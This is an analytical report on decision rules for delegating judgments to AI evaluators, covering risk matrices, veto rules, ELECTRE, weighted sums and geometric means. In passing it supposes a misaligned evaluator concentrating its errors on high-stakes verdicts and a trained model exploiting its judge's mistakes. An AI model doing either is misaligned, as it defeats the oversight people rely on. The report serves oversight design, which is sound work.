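Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the problem on estimates for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, the kind of strong negative relationship that Cox's argument concerns. The matrix did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order across its low and medium categories. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added invented cases that fitted the trend in the data. However, the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Negative correlation therefore makes severe failure possible, but the extent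 of the failure depends on the frequencies and severities of the actual cases.

More broadly, Talbot argues that matrices are quick, present complicated information compactly and make people discuss risks they might otherwise ignore. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot helped build a risk-assessment platform that offers matrices, so he has an interest in defending them, but his point about discussion is plausible. When two managers place the same judgment in different cells, they discover a disagreement they can investigate.

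The evidence that matrices communicate risk better than text is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people, most of them new to matrices. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 on questions comparing flood risks, against 7.2 for people who read a short text, a difference that chance could explain. In the second, matrices beat text on a broader score. The labels on the axes had a larger effect. Where each band was five times the previous one, numbering the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average comparison score from 7.6 to 10.4. An organisation that uses a matrix should therefore print real loss amounts on the stakes axis.

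Julian Talbot also objects that criticism based on 2×2 matrices is misplaced because people rarely, if ever, use them in practice. But the MIT CISR matrix is 2×2, and so is the grid that Singapore's data protection regulator recommends for deciding how far to involve people in AI decisions. Talbot's strongest reply to Cox is that people should use a matrix to inform a decision, not to determine it. Vatanpour and colleagues agree, so they advise against abandoning matrices altogether. This defence doesn't cover an organisation that delegates a judgment because of the cell it falls in, since the matrix then determines the decision and a reversal directly produces the wrong safeguard.

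### Whether verifiability and stakes are correlated in the harmful direction

For AI evaluators, the harmful pattern is that the judgments with the most at stake are also the easiest to check. There is good reason to expect this pattern. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management creates a negative correlation between severity and probability, because people work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. Similarly, organisations pay for formal proofs where mistakes could kill people, but few would pay anyone to check a ranking of chat replies.

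Some factors would instead make misses more likely as stakes rise. Whether a new model is safe to release is hard to check however much an organisation spends, and a misaligned evaluator might concentrate its errors where its verdicts have the largest consequences. Such a pattern of misses is worse for the organisation but makes the matrix better at ranking the cases.

The way judgments are selected for a matrix probably makes the harmful pattern more likely. Nobody needs a matrix to delegate a harmless judgment that is easy to check, or to refuse to delegate a dangerous one that nobody can check. The cases people argue about are mostly strong on one criterion and weak on the other, so the correlation among them will tend to be harmful even if the two criteria are unrelated across all the organisation's judgments.

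An organisation can test this by calculating the rank correlation between miss probability and loss for the judgments it plans to place on the grid. If the correlation is clearly negative and the organisation has usable numbers for both, it should multiply probability by loss for each judgment and compare the products instead of relying on the cells.

### The two criteria left off the grid

A matrix of verifiability and stakes gives the same decision for any two judgments with the same two ratings, however much they differ in optimization pressure or auditability. Suppose two teams use the same judge to grade summaries of support calls. One puts the grades in a weekly report, and the other trains a model to earn higher grades. If the teams rate the judge before training starts, both uses fall in the same cell, although only the second will train a model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

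One remedy is to build the missing criterion into an axis. If the second team uses a catch rate measured under training pressure, its use of the judge may move to another cell, as most of the judges in Wang's experiment would have done with a boundary at 0.5. The stakes axis can also account for part of auditability, since an error that nobody can trace may cause harm for longer. But it leaves out other benefits of auditability, such as allowing a rejected job applicant to contest the verdict.

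Another remedy is to draw several grids. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 uses a third factor, controllability, and Krisper presents the scheme as three grids, one for each level of controllability. But the number of cells grows quickly as criteria are added. Two criteria with three bands each need 9 cells and four need 81, which people would struggle to fill consistently.

Many organisations leave the other factors to judgment. The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, the source of the Singaporean grid, uses probability and severity of harm as its axes but warns that other factors may matter, such as the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. It describes how the ride-hailing company Grab fully automated its trip allocations, partly because a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone and partly because people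 could not review over 5,000 allocations a minute. The decision is reasonable, but nobody could reconstruct it from the grid alone. An organisation that leaves important factors outside the grid should write down how they can change the result, as One NZ did with prices.

### How the mixed cells create a veto or a trade-off

Nearly everyone would delegate a judgment that is easy to check and low-stakes, and keep one that is hard to check and high-stakes. If we leave human review aside for simplicity, the same 2×2 grid can represent quite different rules, depending on whether each of the two mixed cells is delegated.

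| Rule in the grid | Easy to check, high stakes | Hard to check, low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Don't delegate | Don't delegate |
| Trade-off | Delegate | Delegate |
| Stakes alone | Don't delegate | Delegate |

The veto permits delegation only if both ratings are good, while the trade-off requires just one good rating. If only one of the mixed cells, which pair a good rating with a bad one, permits delegation, then one criterion has no effect on the decision, as in PDPC's example of an online food shop. A bad product recommendation has low severity, so the framework accepts full automation whether the probability of one is high or low.

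Larger grids allow more gradual trade-offs, sometimes without making them obvious. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4. Wall describes the cell scores as products, but the printed numbers are in fact weighted sums:

score = 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × consequence

A catastrophic event that almost never happens and a highly likely event with marginal consequences both score 2.8, and both cells are yellow. Someone looking only at the colours could easily miss that the Army had decided to treat these two risks alike.

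Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix also lead to a trade-off. Eight to Late explains three of them: (1) every case in the top category must carry more risk than every case in the bottom one, (2) a gradual increase in probability and severity must not jump from the bottom category straight to the top, and (3) cases with equal risk should get equal ratings, as far as a grid allows. No 2×2 matrix can meet the second condition, because a diagonal line can pass directly from the lowest-risk cell to the highest-risk one.

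Only one 3×3 matrix with three ratings meets all the conditions. Every cell in the lowest band of either axis gets the best rating, the cell that is highest on both axes gets the worst, and the remaining three get the middle rating. If the best rating means delegation, the organisation would delegate a judgment with the maximum possible loss whenever the miss probability was in its lowest third. This matrix still ranks some larger risks as safer than smaller ones. A miss probability of 0.33 with a loss of 1.0 leads to delegation, while 0.34 on both axes leads to human review, although the product of probability and loss is only about a third as large in the second case.

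An organisation that wants high stakes to block delegation therefore can't meet Cox's conditions. Its veto can still be rational, because the conditions assume that probability times loss measures everything that matters. According to Wall, a decision-maker may care about catastrophic losses more than their size alone implies, and can fill in the cells accordingly.

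## Veto rules and lexical orderings

A grid can show a veto on two criteria, but an organisation that cares about four has to write the rule out. A written veto rule is easy to confuse with a lexical ordering, or with the veto thresholds in ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that combines voting with vetoes. All three limit how far a strength can make up for a weakness, but they can lead to different decisions about the same judgment.

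### Conjunctive rules, lexical orderings and ELECTRE

Decision theorists call a veto rule with a floor on every criterion a conjunctive rule. If xᵢ is the favourable score on criterion i and fᵢ is the floor, then:

delegate if and only if xᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every criterion i

A score far above its floor has the same effect as a score exactly on it.

A lexical ordering has no floors. To write out the definition in an encyclopedia entry on the *lexicographic decision rule* (2021), number the criteria from most to least important, and let k be the first one on which options x and y have different scores:

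x ranks above y if and only if xₖ > yₖ

A lexical ordering ranks judgments as candidates for delegation but does not show whether any of them is suitable to delegate. To decide that, an organisation can compare the AI evaluator with the people who would otherwise do the work. Suppose the most important criterion is the share of dangerous transcripts missed. If people miss 2.0 per cent and the evaluator misses 2.1 per cent, the judgment stays with people, even if the evaluator costs a hundredth as much.

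Bernard Roy and others developed the ELECTRE methods in France from the late 1960s, after running into practical difficulties with scoring. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, explains them through an analogy with voting. Each criterion has a weight, which works as its number of votes. One option counts as at least as good as another if a large enough majority of the votes supports that claim and no opposing criterion shows too large a difference. A later version, ELECTRE TRI, compares each option with a fixed reference level on every criterion, which suits decisions about delegation better. In a simplified form, let bᵢ be the reference level, wᵢ the weight (the weights add up to 1), λ the required majority and vᵢ the veto threshold:

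delegate if and only if the weights of the criteria with xᵢ ≥ bᵢ add up to at least λ, and no criterion has xᵢ < bᵢ − vᵢ

A score slightly below the reference level loses only that criterion's votes, while a score far below it blocks delegation regardless of the vote. If λ is 1, every criterion must reach its reference level, and the rule becomes conjunctive.

The table applies the rules to three invented judgments. Every floor and reference level is 0.5. The ELECTRE weights are 0.3 each for verifiability and stakes and 0.2 each for optimization pressure and auditability. The required majority is 0.7, and the veto threshold is 0.3, so any score below 0.2 blocks delegation. The lexical ordering starts with stakes, followed by verifiability, optimization pressure and auditability.

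| Judgment | Verifiability | Stakes | Optimization pressure | Auditability | Conjunctive rule | ELECTRE rule | Lexical rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving small refunds | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Delegate | Delegate | 3 |
| Tagging archive photos | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Don't delegate | Delegate | 1 |
| Rewarding a trial chatbot | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Don't delegate | Don't delegate | 2 |

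Photo tagging scores below the auditability floor, so the conjunctive rule blocks it. The ELECTRE rule delegates it because the other three criteria have 0.8 of the votes and its auditability score of 0.4 is not low enough for a veto. The chatbot's reward also gets 0.8 of the votes, but its pressure score of 0.1 triggers the veto. The lexical ordering still ranks the chatbot above the refunds because the chatbot has a higher stakes score, and the ordering ignores the criteria after that.

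That is a serious weakness when the scores are measurements. Two measured scores are rarely equal, so the most important criterion settles almost every comparison and the others might as well not exist. An organisation could treat small differences as ties, but the ranking may then go in circles. Suppose stakes scores within 0.1 of each other count as equal and verifiability breaks the tie:

| Judgment | Stakes | Verifiability |
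|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.68 | 0.7 |

Y beats X and Z beats Y on verifiability, but X beats Z on stakes, so the ranking is circular. Sorting the stakes scores into fixed bands prevents this, but, as in a matrix, a small difference in score can then put two judgments in different bands. A lexical ordering is therefore most useful for deciding which judgments to automate first among those that have already passed some other test.

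ELECTRE has a different limitation here, because a majority vote among only four criteria is crude. In *ELECTRE Methods*, Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) consider these methods better suited to problems with more than five criteria, up to 12 or 13.

### Finding the floors

A manager who has to set a minimum for auditability will probably pick a round number. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, argues that analysts should infer such parameters from how the decision-maker would classify concrete cases, rather than ask for them.

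The analyst must first learn which combinations of good scores are enough. Four criteria allow 168 possible patterns, but five questions are enough to confirm a conjunctive rule. One question is about a judgment with four excellent scores, and each of the others is about a judgment with one terrible score and three excellent ones. If the manager would delegate only the first, and a better score never counts against delegation, then every judgment with two or more terrible scores must fail too.

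The next step is to find each floor by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. Ersek Uyanık illustrates this with an imaginary car buyer who is happy with a price of €16,000 and unhappy with €19,000. The analyst keeps the car's other features fixed and asks about €17,500, which the buyer accepts. The buyer then rejects €18,250 and accepts €17,875. No car on the list costs between €17,875 and €18,250, so they settle on a limit of €18,000. For a score between 0 and 1, five such questions narrow the floor to a range of about 0.03, so four criteria require 20 questions.

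The method assumes that the manager answers consistently and does not trade criteria against one another. The analyst can test the second assumption by improving the already good stakes score of a judgment that the manager rejected for poor verifiability. If the manager now accepts the judgment, the better stakes score has compensated for poor verifiability, and a conjunctive rule misrepresents what the manager wants.

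An organisation with a record of past decisions can start from those instead. Suppose it has made four:

| Past judgment | Verifiability | Stakes | Optimization pressure | Auditability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Delegated |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Delegated |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Kept with people |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Kept with people |

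If managers followed a conjunctive rule, the floor on each criterion can be no higher than the lowest score they accepted on it, so the floors are at most 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, in column order. Judgment C clears three of these limits, so it must have failed on stakes. The stakes floor is therefore above 0.3 and at most 0.5. Judgment D may have failed on verifiability, optimization pressure or both. If the managers would delegate a hypothetical judgment that scores 0.5 on verifiability and 1.0 on everything else, D must have failed on optimization pressure.

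Larger records and more flexible rules require software. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017) turns the search into a logic problem, where a program looks for floors and combinations of criteria that reproduce the past decisions. *Learning MR-Sort rules with coalitional veto*, by Sobrie, Mousseau and Pirlot, describes an algorithm that learns a majority rule and its vetoes together. Researchers can also infer lexical orderings from choices, as Yee, Dahan and colleagues did with 339 people who evaluated smartphones.

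Small sets of examples usually fit many different rules. Ersek Uyanık describes a cautious approach of checking a new case against every rule that fits the examples. In the example above, a judgment with a verifiability score of 0.55 and 0.9 on everything else would pass under some of the possible floors and fail under others, so human review is the sensible choice until someone settles the floor.

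To set an ELECTRE-style veto threshold, Bouyssou suggests asking the decision-maker to compare two hypothetical options. The first is nearly the worst possible on one criterion and the second is nearly the best on it, but the first is better on everything else. If the decision-maker still judges the first option at least as good, the criterion should have no veto. Otherwise the analyst narrows the gap until the decision-maker does, and sets the threshold slightly above that gap. Sometimes people notice that they need a veto only when they see what the rule would accept. Ersek Uyanık's car buyer ends up with three good cars out of 14, then realises that one of them accelerates too slowly. A veto on acceleration removes that car and changes nothing else.

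Floors inferred from past choices reproduce the mistakes in those choices. A team that delegated carelessly for a year and by luck avoided bad outcomes will end up with low floors. Bouyssou argues that looking for the "true" parameters makes little sense when the decision-maker is an institution whose preferences are only partly formed. The organisation should treat the floors as a convention and check how many decisions would change if it moved each one slightly.

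### Reasons for a veto

The main argument for vetoes is that strengths elsewhere cannot make up for certain failures. Engineers write safety goals on this principle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes one as an illustration: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A device with one part that can kill someone when it breaks does not meet that goal, even if the device is cheap, reliable and well documented. Similarly, a complete log of an AI judge's verdicts does not undo the release of a dangerous model.

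However, this argument supports a floor only where the failure cannot be repaired. Low verifiability matters little when a wrong verdict does no harm, as with most judgments about holiday photos. An organisation that sets a high floor on all four criteria because one of them needs it will keep people doing a lot of harmless work that it could delegate.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, defines a system as non-compensatory if no number of satisfied conditions can offset the failure of a required one. Lavi claims that no choice of weights can guarantee the same result, and proposes a non-compensatory boundary for every AI decision that takes effect in the world. The system may act only if all required conditions hold. If one fails, the system waits, passes the case to someone else or asks for more information.

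Lavi describes an online platform whose AI proposes to suspend an account immediately. The system has flagged the account repeatedly, its behaviour resembles known abuse, the model is highly confident, and there was earlier suspicious activity. A weighted score of these signals passes the threshold, so a conventional system suspends the account. But nobody has checked the context. The signals could come from a hacked device or from a group of users who coordinated their reports. If checking the context is a required condition, the platform escalates the case or requests information instead.

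This example shows how the two rules differ, but Lavi invented it and offers no data on which rule leads to fewer mistakes. It also depends on delay doing little harm. If the account belongs to a fraudster, every hour of delay may cost someone their savings. An organisation should therefore ask what happens to the case while it waits, and whether the people who receive it are better at judging it than the AI.

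A refusal under a veto rule also comes with a reason. The platform can tell its staff that the contextual check is missing, so they know what would change the outcome. A weighted score of 0.68 against a threshold of 0.70 is less informative, because staff could raise it by improving almost anything.

A veto also doesn't require managers to set an exchange rate between criteria, such as how much extra auditability would justify a given increase in stakes, which most would find baffling. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because a manager who raises the verifiability floor from 0.5 to 0.6 has implicitly decided that the added protection is worth the work that people will now have to do.

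Finally, a floor set in advance makes it harder for people to talk themselves into a decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists this among the benefits of fixed limits on risk, since people who want to go ahead with a project are tempted to decide afterwards that its risk is acceptable. An eager manager can look for extra points on any criterion under a weighted score, but has to deal with the criterion that failed under a veto rule.

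### Vetoes in EU law and developer policy

Article 6(3) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a veto of this kind. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including recruitment and credit scoring, and normally treats systems for these uses as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

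- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance or reliability. A tool that only converts job applications into a standard format could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also predicts how well each applicant would perform, however accurate it is and however carefully a recruiter reads its output.

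A system can qualify for the exemption by meeting any one of the four conditions, but profiling alone disqualifies it. This veto only removes the lighter treatment, so the provider may still offer the system if it fulfils the heavier duties. An organisation could similarly rule out delegation when a floor is missed but still allow the AI evaluator to assist a human reviewer.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, use vetoes based on what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues call the trigger a capability threshold, a level of ability above which the developer must add safeguards before going ahead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any one of these domains needs sufficient safeguards against the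 associated harm before deployment, even if its capabilities in the other domains are low. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development as well.

These capability thresholds determine when a developer must add safeguards, but the developer still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. If an AI evaluator makes that judgment, the developer needs a separate rule for delegating it, because the thresholds don't measure the evaluator's reliability.

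### Small shortfalls and wasted strengths

Critics object that under a veto rule a tiny shortfall outweighs any benefit. With a floor of 0.5, a judgment that scores 0.49 on auditability stays with people even if it scores 1.0 on everything else and delegating it would save thousands of hours. Measurement error makes this worse, because a score near the floor can fall on either side by chance, as can a score near the edge of a band in a matrix.

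Part of the objection applies to any rule with a cutoff, since a weighted score also treats 0.699 and 0.700 differently. But a conjunctive rule has a cutoff on every criterion, so more judgments will fall near a cutoff. It also never lets a large benefit make up for missing the cutoff on another criterion, whereas a weighted rule can let a large benefit offset a low score elsewhere.

A veto rule can use two thresholds per criterion instead of one, so that a small measurement error moves a judgment by only one level of supervision. Koessler and colleagues describe such an arrangement in the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For an AI evaluator, people could keep judgments with a verifiability score below 0.4 and review the evaluator's verdicts on those scoring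 from 0.4 to 0.6. Above 0.6, the criterion wouldn't block delegation.

ELECTRE TRI offers a smoother version, in which an objection grows gradually as a score falls. Let C be the share of votes in favour, and let D be the strength of one criterion's objection, from 0 to 1. While D is no greater than C, the objection has no effect beyond the lost votes. Above that point, the support for delegation falls:

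support = C × (1 − D) / (1 − C)

In the chatbot example, C is 0.8. Suppose the objection from optimization pressure starts at a score of 0.4 and reaches full strength at 0.2. Support then stays at 0.8 until the pressure score drops to 0.24, then falls to 0.4 at a score of 0.22 and to zero at 0.20. If the organisation compares the result with a single majority threshold of 0.7, the gradual veto only moves the abrupt cutoff from 0.20 to about 0.235. The gradual veto is useful when intermediate support leads to an intermediate decision, such as human review.

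Critics also point out that under a conjunctive rule, it makes no difference how far a score exceeds its floor. With four criteria and all floors at 0.5, the rule delegates a judgment that scores 0.5 on every criterion and rejects one that scores 1.0 on three and 0.49 on the fourth. Most people would sooner trust the AI with the second judgment.

Defenders can reply that passing the floors only makes delegation permissible, and that the organisation can rank the permitted judgments in some other way. This works if the organisation has limited capacity and automates the best candidates first. It fails if the organisation delegates everything that passes, because an evaluator that is barely verifiable, under considerable pressure and only just auditable may be a bad choice even though no single weakness would disqualify it. Raising all the floors could exclude such judgments, but it would also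 exclude those with one moderate weakness and no others.

### False refusals

Every added criterion gives a sound judgment another chance to fail by mistake. Suppose there are four criteria, and measurement error puts 10 per cent of sound judgments below the floor on each. If the errors are independent, the share of sound judgments that pass is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

The rule therefore blocks 34 per cent of the judgments that the AI could safely have made. The figure would be 19 per cent with two criteria and 57 per cent with eight. With four criteria, it would fall to 10 per cent only if the error rate on each were cut to 2.6 per cent.

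In practice the errors may overlap. If the same sound judgments failed every criterion, the rule would refuse only 10 per cent of sound judgments. If none failed more than one criterion, it would refuse 40 per cent. Ratings of verifiability and optimization pressure often depend on the same catch-rate measurements, so some overlap is likely and the true figure is probably below 34 per cent.

Measuring again whenever a judgment misses a floor rejects fewer sound judgments but lets more unsound ones pass. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, a sound judgment will fail twice on a given criterion only 1 per cent of the time, and its chance of doing so on at least one of four criteria drops to about 4 per cent. But an unsound judgment with a 10 per cent chance of passing a floor it should miss would have a 19 per cent chance with two attempts. Lowering the floors also lets more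 unsound judgments pass. Larger samples are more expensive, but they can reduce both kinds of error at once.

Having people review the AI's verdicts, instead of refusing to delegate, makes each mistake less harmful. If a sound judgment misses a floor, review takes some of the reviewers' time, but the organisation still benefits from the AI's work. The reviewers' decisions also provide evidence about whether the floor is in the right place, because an evaluator whose verdicts they almost never overturn may be worth measuring again. This only works if the reviewers examine the evidence for themselves. It is also impractical in training, where a single run can require more verdicts than people could read. For a training reward, the realistic alternatives to delegation are a better judge, a shorter run or a different reward.

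### Ratings just above the floor

Once people know the minimum standard, they have a reason to make sure their projects meet it. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates of risk. A team that wants to automate a judgment might test the AI evaluator with planted errors that are unusually easy to catch, or repeat a test until the result is good enough.

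Weighted scores encourage the same behaviour and are in one way easier to manipulate, because a team can inflate whichever rating is hardest to check. Under a veto rule, the team has to change the rating that failed. It can do little if that rating is a catch rate that someone else measured with secret test cases. A stakes rating is easier to influence because it depends on estimates of losses that may never have occurred.

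An organisation can check the ratings for signs of manipulation. If 30 judgments score between 0.50 and 0.55 on a criterion with a floor of 0.50, and only four score between 0.45 and 0.50, it should remeasure a random sample of the 30. Teams may have produced this cluster honestly by improving their systems until they passed, in which case the new measurements should confirm the old ones.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, mainly because estimates of risk from AI are still so unreliable. Their advice fits the stakes criterion better than verifiability, because people can often measure verifiability directly. But a floor that managers may override gives less protection against the wishful thinking it was meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise is to let only someone who gains nothing from the delegation grant exceptions,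 and to require a written reason for each one.

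## Weighted sums and products

Unlike a veto rule, a weighted sum gives a judgment credit for every point on every criterion. If xᵢ is the favourable score on criterion i, wᵢ its weight and τ the admission threshold, then:

delegate if and only if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ ≥ τ

No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1, so the total also runs from 0 to 1.

### Weights as exchange rates

A weight only sets how much of one score makes up for a loss on another. It doesn't measure importance on its own, though people often choose weights by asking how important each criterion is. With a weight of 0.3 on stakes and 0.2 on auditability, a 0.1 drop in the stakes score lowers the total by 0.03, and a 0.15 rise in the auditability score makes up for it.

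The exchange rate also depends on how the organisation sets its scales. On the logarithmic stakes scale where a loss of €10 scores 1 and a loss of €10 million scores 0, each tenfold increase in the loss lowers the score by a sixth and the total by 0.05, which a gain of 0.25 in auditability would offset. If the scale ended at €100,000 instead, each tenfold increase would lower the total by 0.075, and offsetting it would take a gain of 0.375. The same increase in loss would then count for half as much again, even though neither the weight of 0.3 nor the organisation's view of stakes had changed.

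It is therefore better to ask managers about a concrete exchange. If a judgment scores 0.5 on every criterion, how much would auditability have to improve before they would accept a loss ten times as large? If they say 0.25, stakes should have 1.5 times the weight of auditability on the longer scale. Three questions of this kind determine all four weights. A manager who replies that no improvement in auditability would be enough wants a limit on stakes, and the rule should probably include one.

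### When trade-offs depend on a third criterion

An additive score fits an organisation's preferences only if the rate at which the organisation would trade some criteria for others does not depend on the levels of the rest (mutual preferential independence). If this condition holds and at least three criteria matter, some additive score represents the preferences under mild technical conditions, although the ratings may need rescaling first. A plain weighted sum also requires that raising a criterion's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 be worth as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

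The four criteria probably violate the condition. If a wrong verdict is easy to undo, finding it in next week's audit is almost as good as catching it before it takes effect, so a manager might give up 0.1 of verifiability for 0.15 of auditability. If the verdict leads to the release of a dangerous model, the audit comes too late and the same exchange would be reckless. No single pair of weights fits both situations, but an organisation can reduce the problem by using separate weights for reversible and irreversible verdicts.

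The ratings on two criteria can be correlated, as those for verifiability and optimization pressure are, even when the organisation trades one criterion off against the other at a constant rate.

### When other scores can make up for a zero

Suppose a judgment scores 0 on criterion j. Its total is highest when every other score is 1, and it then equals 1 − wⱼ. This limit is highest for the criterion with the smallest weight, so:

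a judgment with a zero can pass if and only if τ ≤ 1 − (smallest weight)

If the threshold is at or below one minus the smallest weight, a judgment with a zero on the lightest criterion and perfect scores elsewhere will pass. If the threshold is above this limit, no judgment with a zero on any criterion can pass. The limit is 0.75 with four weights of 0.25, and 0.9 with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

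The same reasoning applies to floors above zero, which most veto rules have. If the score on criterion j is below a floor f, the total must be below 1 − wⱼ(1 − f). With four equally weighted criteria and a floor of 0.3, this limit is 1 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.825, so the threshold must be at least 0.825 to block every judgment that scores below the floor on any criterion.

| Weight of the weak criterion | Highest possible total if it scores 0 | The total stays below this if it scores under 0.3 |
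|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.720 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.790 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.860 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.930 |

A single threshold can therefore act as a veto on the heavy criteria while allowing trade-offs on the light ones, possibly without the organisation realising it. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.75, a zero on either of the two heaviest criteria prevents delegation, but good scores elsewhere can offset a zero on one of the other two.

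Setting a weighted sum's threshold high enough to enforce floors also rejects many judgments that clear every floor. With equal weights and floors of 0.3, the threshold must be 0.825, which rejects a judgment that scores 0.8 on all four criteria. If scores were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, a veto rule with those floors would permit 24 per cent of judgments, and the weighted sum would permit 1 per cent.

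### Lavi's claim and Besanson's grid check

Lavi claims that no choice of weights can preserve a veto unless the score becomes an explicit system of hard constraints. The proof starts with a decision that fails one required condition and raises the other signals until the total reaches the threshold. This assumes that the other signals can reach it, but with four equal weights and a threshold of 0.8, three perfect scores give a total of only 0.75. Lavi's required conditions are either met or not met, and when every score is 0 or 1, this weighted rule gives exactly the same decisions as a veto.

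Lavi could reply that such a high threshold turns the score into a hard constraint, which is consistent with the claim. But that reply makes the claim true almost by definition, and an organisation still needs to know which thresholds are high enough. Lavi's example of the suspended account offers a better argument, because none of the signals in that score records whether anyone checked the context, and no threshold can enforce a condition that the score leaves out.

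*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026), a preprint from August 2026, gives the correct limit with a proof. Lavi's paper is also a preprint, but readers can check the argument about the limit in a few lines. Besanson had also claimed too much in an earlier draft, which said that a score would break a veto if it always rose with its inputs and admitted at least one action. A reviewer refuted this with three scores of weight 1 and a threshold of 2.5, which two perfect scores can't reach.

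Besanson then checked how often a weighted score can wrongly allow an action when the threshold is too low. Three controls assess an action that an AI agent proposes, and each gives one of five responses, scored 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. The two lowest responses, escalating the action to a person and blocking it, both mean the action must not go ahead. Of the 125 possible combinations, 98 include at least one of these two responses, so a veto would hold the action in all 98. Besanson tried 264 settings of the weights and threshold, and the worst one allowed the action in 48 of the 98.

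One setting that produces this result puts all the weight on a single control and uses a threshold of 0.5. This ignores the other two controls, so it is a poor test of weighted scoring. Equal weights are more sensible, but they still admit 45 of the 98 at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves three, and any higher threshold leaves none. In each of those three, one control escalates the action and the other two fully approve it. An escalation scores 0.25 rather than zero, so the limit for zeros (0.67 with three equal weights) is too low to stop them, and the limit for floors is needed.

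The 48 of 98 is a count of possible combinations, so it does not predict how often a real system would admit an action it should hold. Besanson still considers weighted scores useful for choosing among options that already meet every hard requirement.

### Products and geometric means

Multiplying the favourable scores penalises a weak criterion more heavily than adding them does. The product of several scores shrinks as criteria are added, so four scores of 0.8 give only 0.41. Taking the fourth root gives the geometric mean, which returns the result to 0.8 and ranks judgments in the same order. With unequal weights, the formula is:

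geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃ × x₄^w₄

The two judgments below have the same weighted sum if the weights are equal, but the product and the geometric mean separate them.

| Scores | Weighted sum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

A geometric mean trades off scores by proportion instead of by points. With equal weights, doubling verifiability from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the mean as much as doubling auditability from 0.4 to 0.8, so a team gains most per point by raising its lowest score. Other scores can make up for a score slightly above zero, but not for a zero. Three perfect scores and a 0.3 have a geometric mean of 0.74, so a threshold of 0.74 is enough to enforce a floor of 0.3, and a judgment that scores 0.8 on everything now passes. If scores were evenly spread, about 3.4 per cent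 of judgments would pass, more than the 1 per cent under the weighted sum but far fewer than the 24 per cent under the veto rule.

In a product, a zero on any criterion rules out delegation, so each scale needs a meaningful zero. On the stakes scale that ends at €10 million, a judgment that could cost €10 million scores 0 and can never be delegated. If the scale ended at €100 million, the same judgment would score 0.14 and might be delegated. The organisation can offset such a change in a weighted sum by adjusting the weight and the threshold, but it can't do so in a product. Products also magnify errors in low ratings. Recording 0.05 instead of 0.10 halves the product but lowers an equally weighted sum by only 0.0125.

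Products also cannot represent trade-offs that depend on a third criterion. The logarithm of a weighted geometric mean is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so the rule still assumes that the trade-off between verifiability and auditability is the same whether or not the harm is reversible.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as members of one family, known as power means:

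power mean = (the average of xᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

A power mean with exponent p = 1 is the ordinary average, and one with p = −1 is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied power means to published ratings of GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities. The model scored 58 out of 100 on the ordinary average and 16 on the geometric mean.

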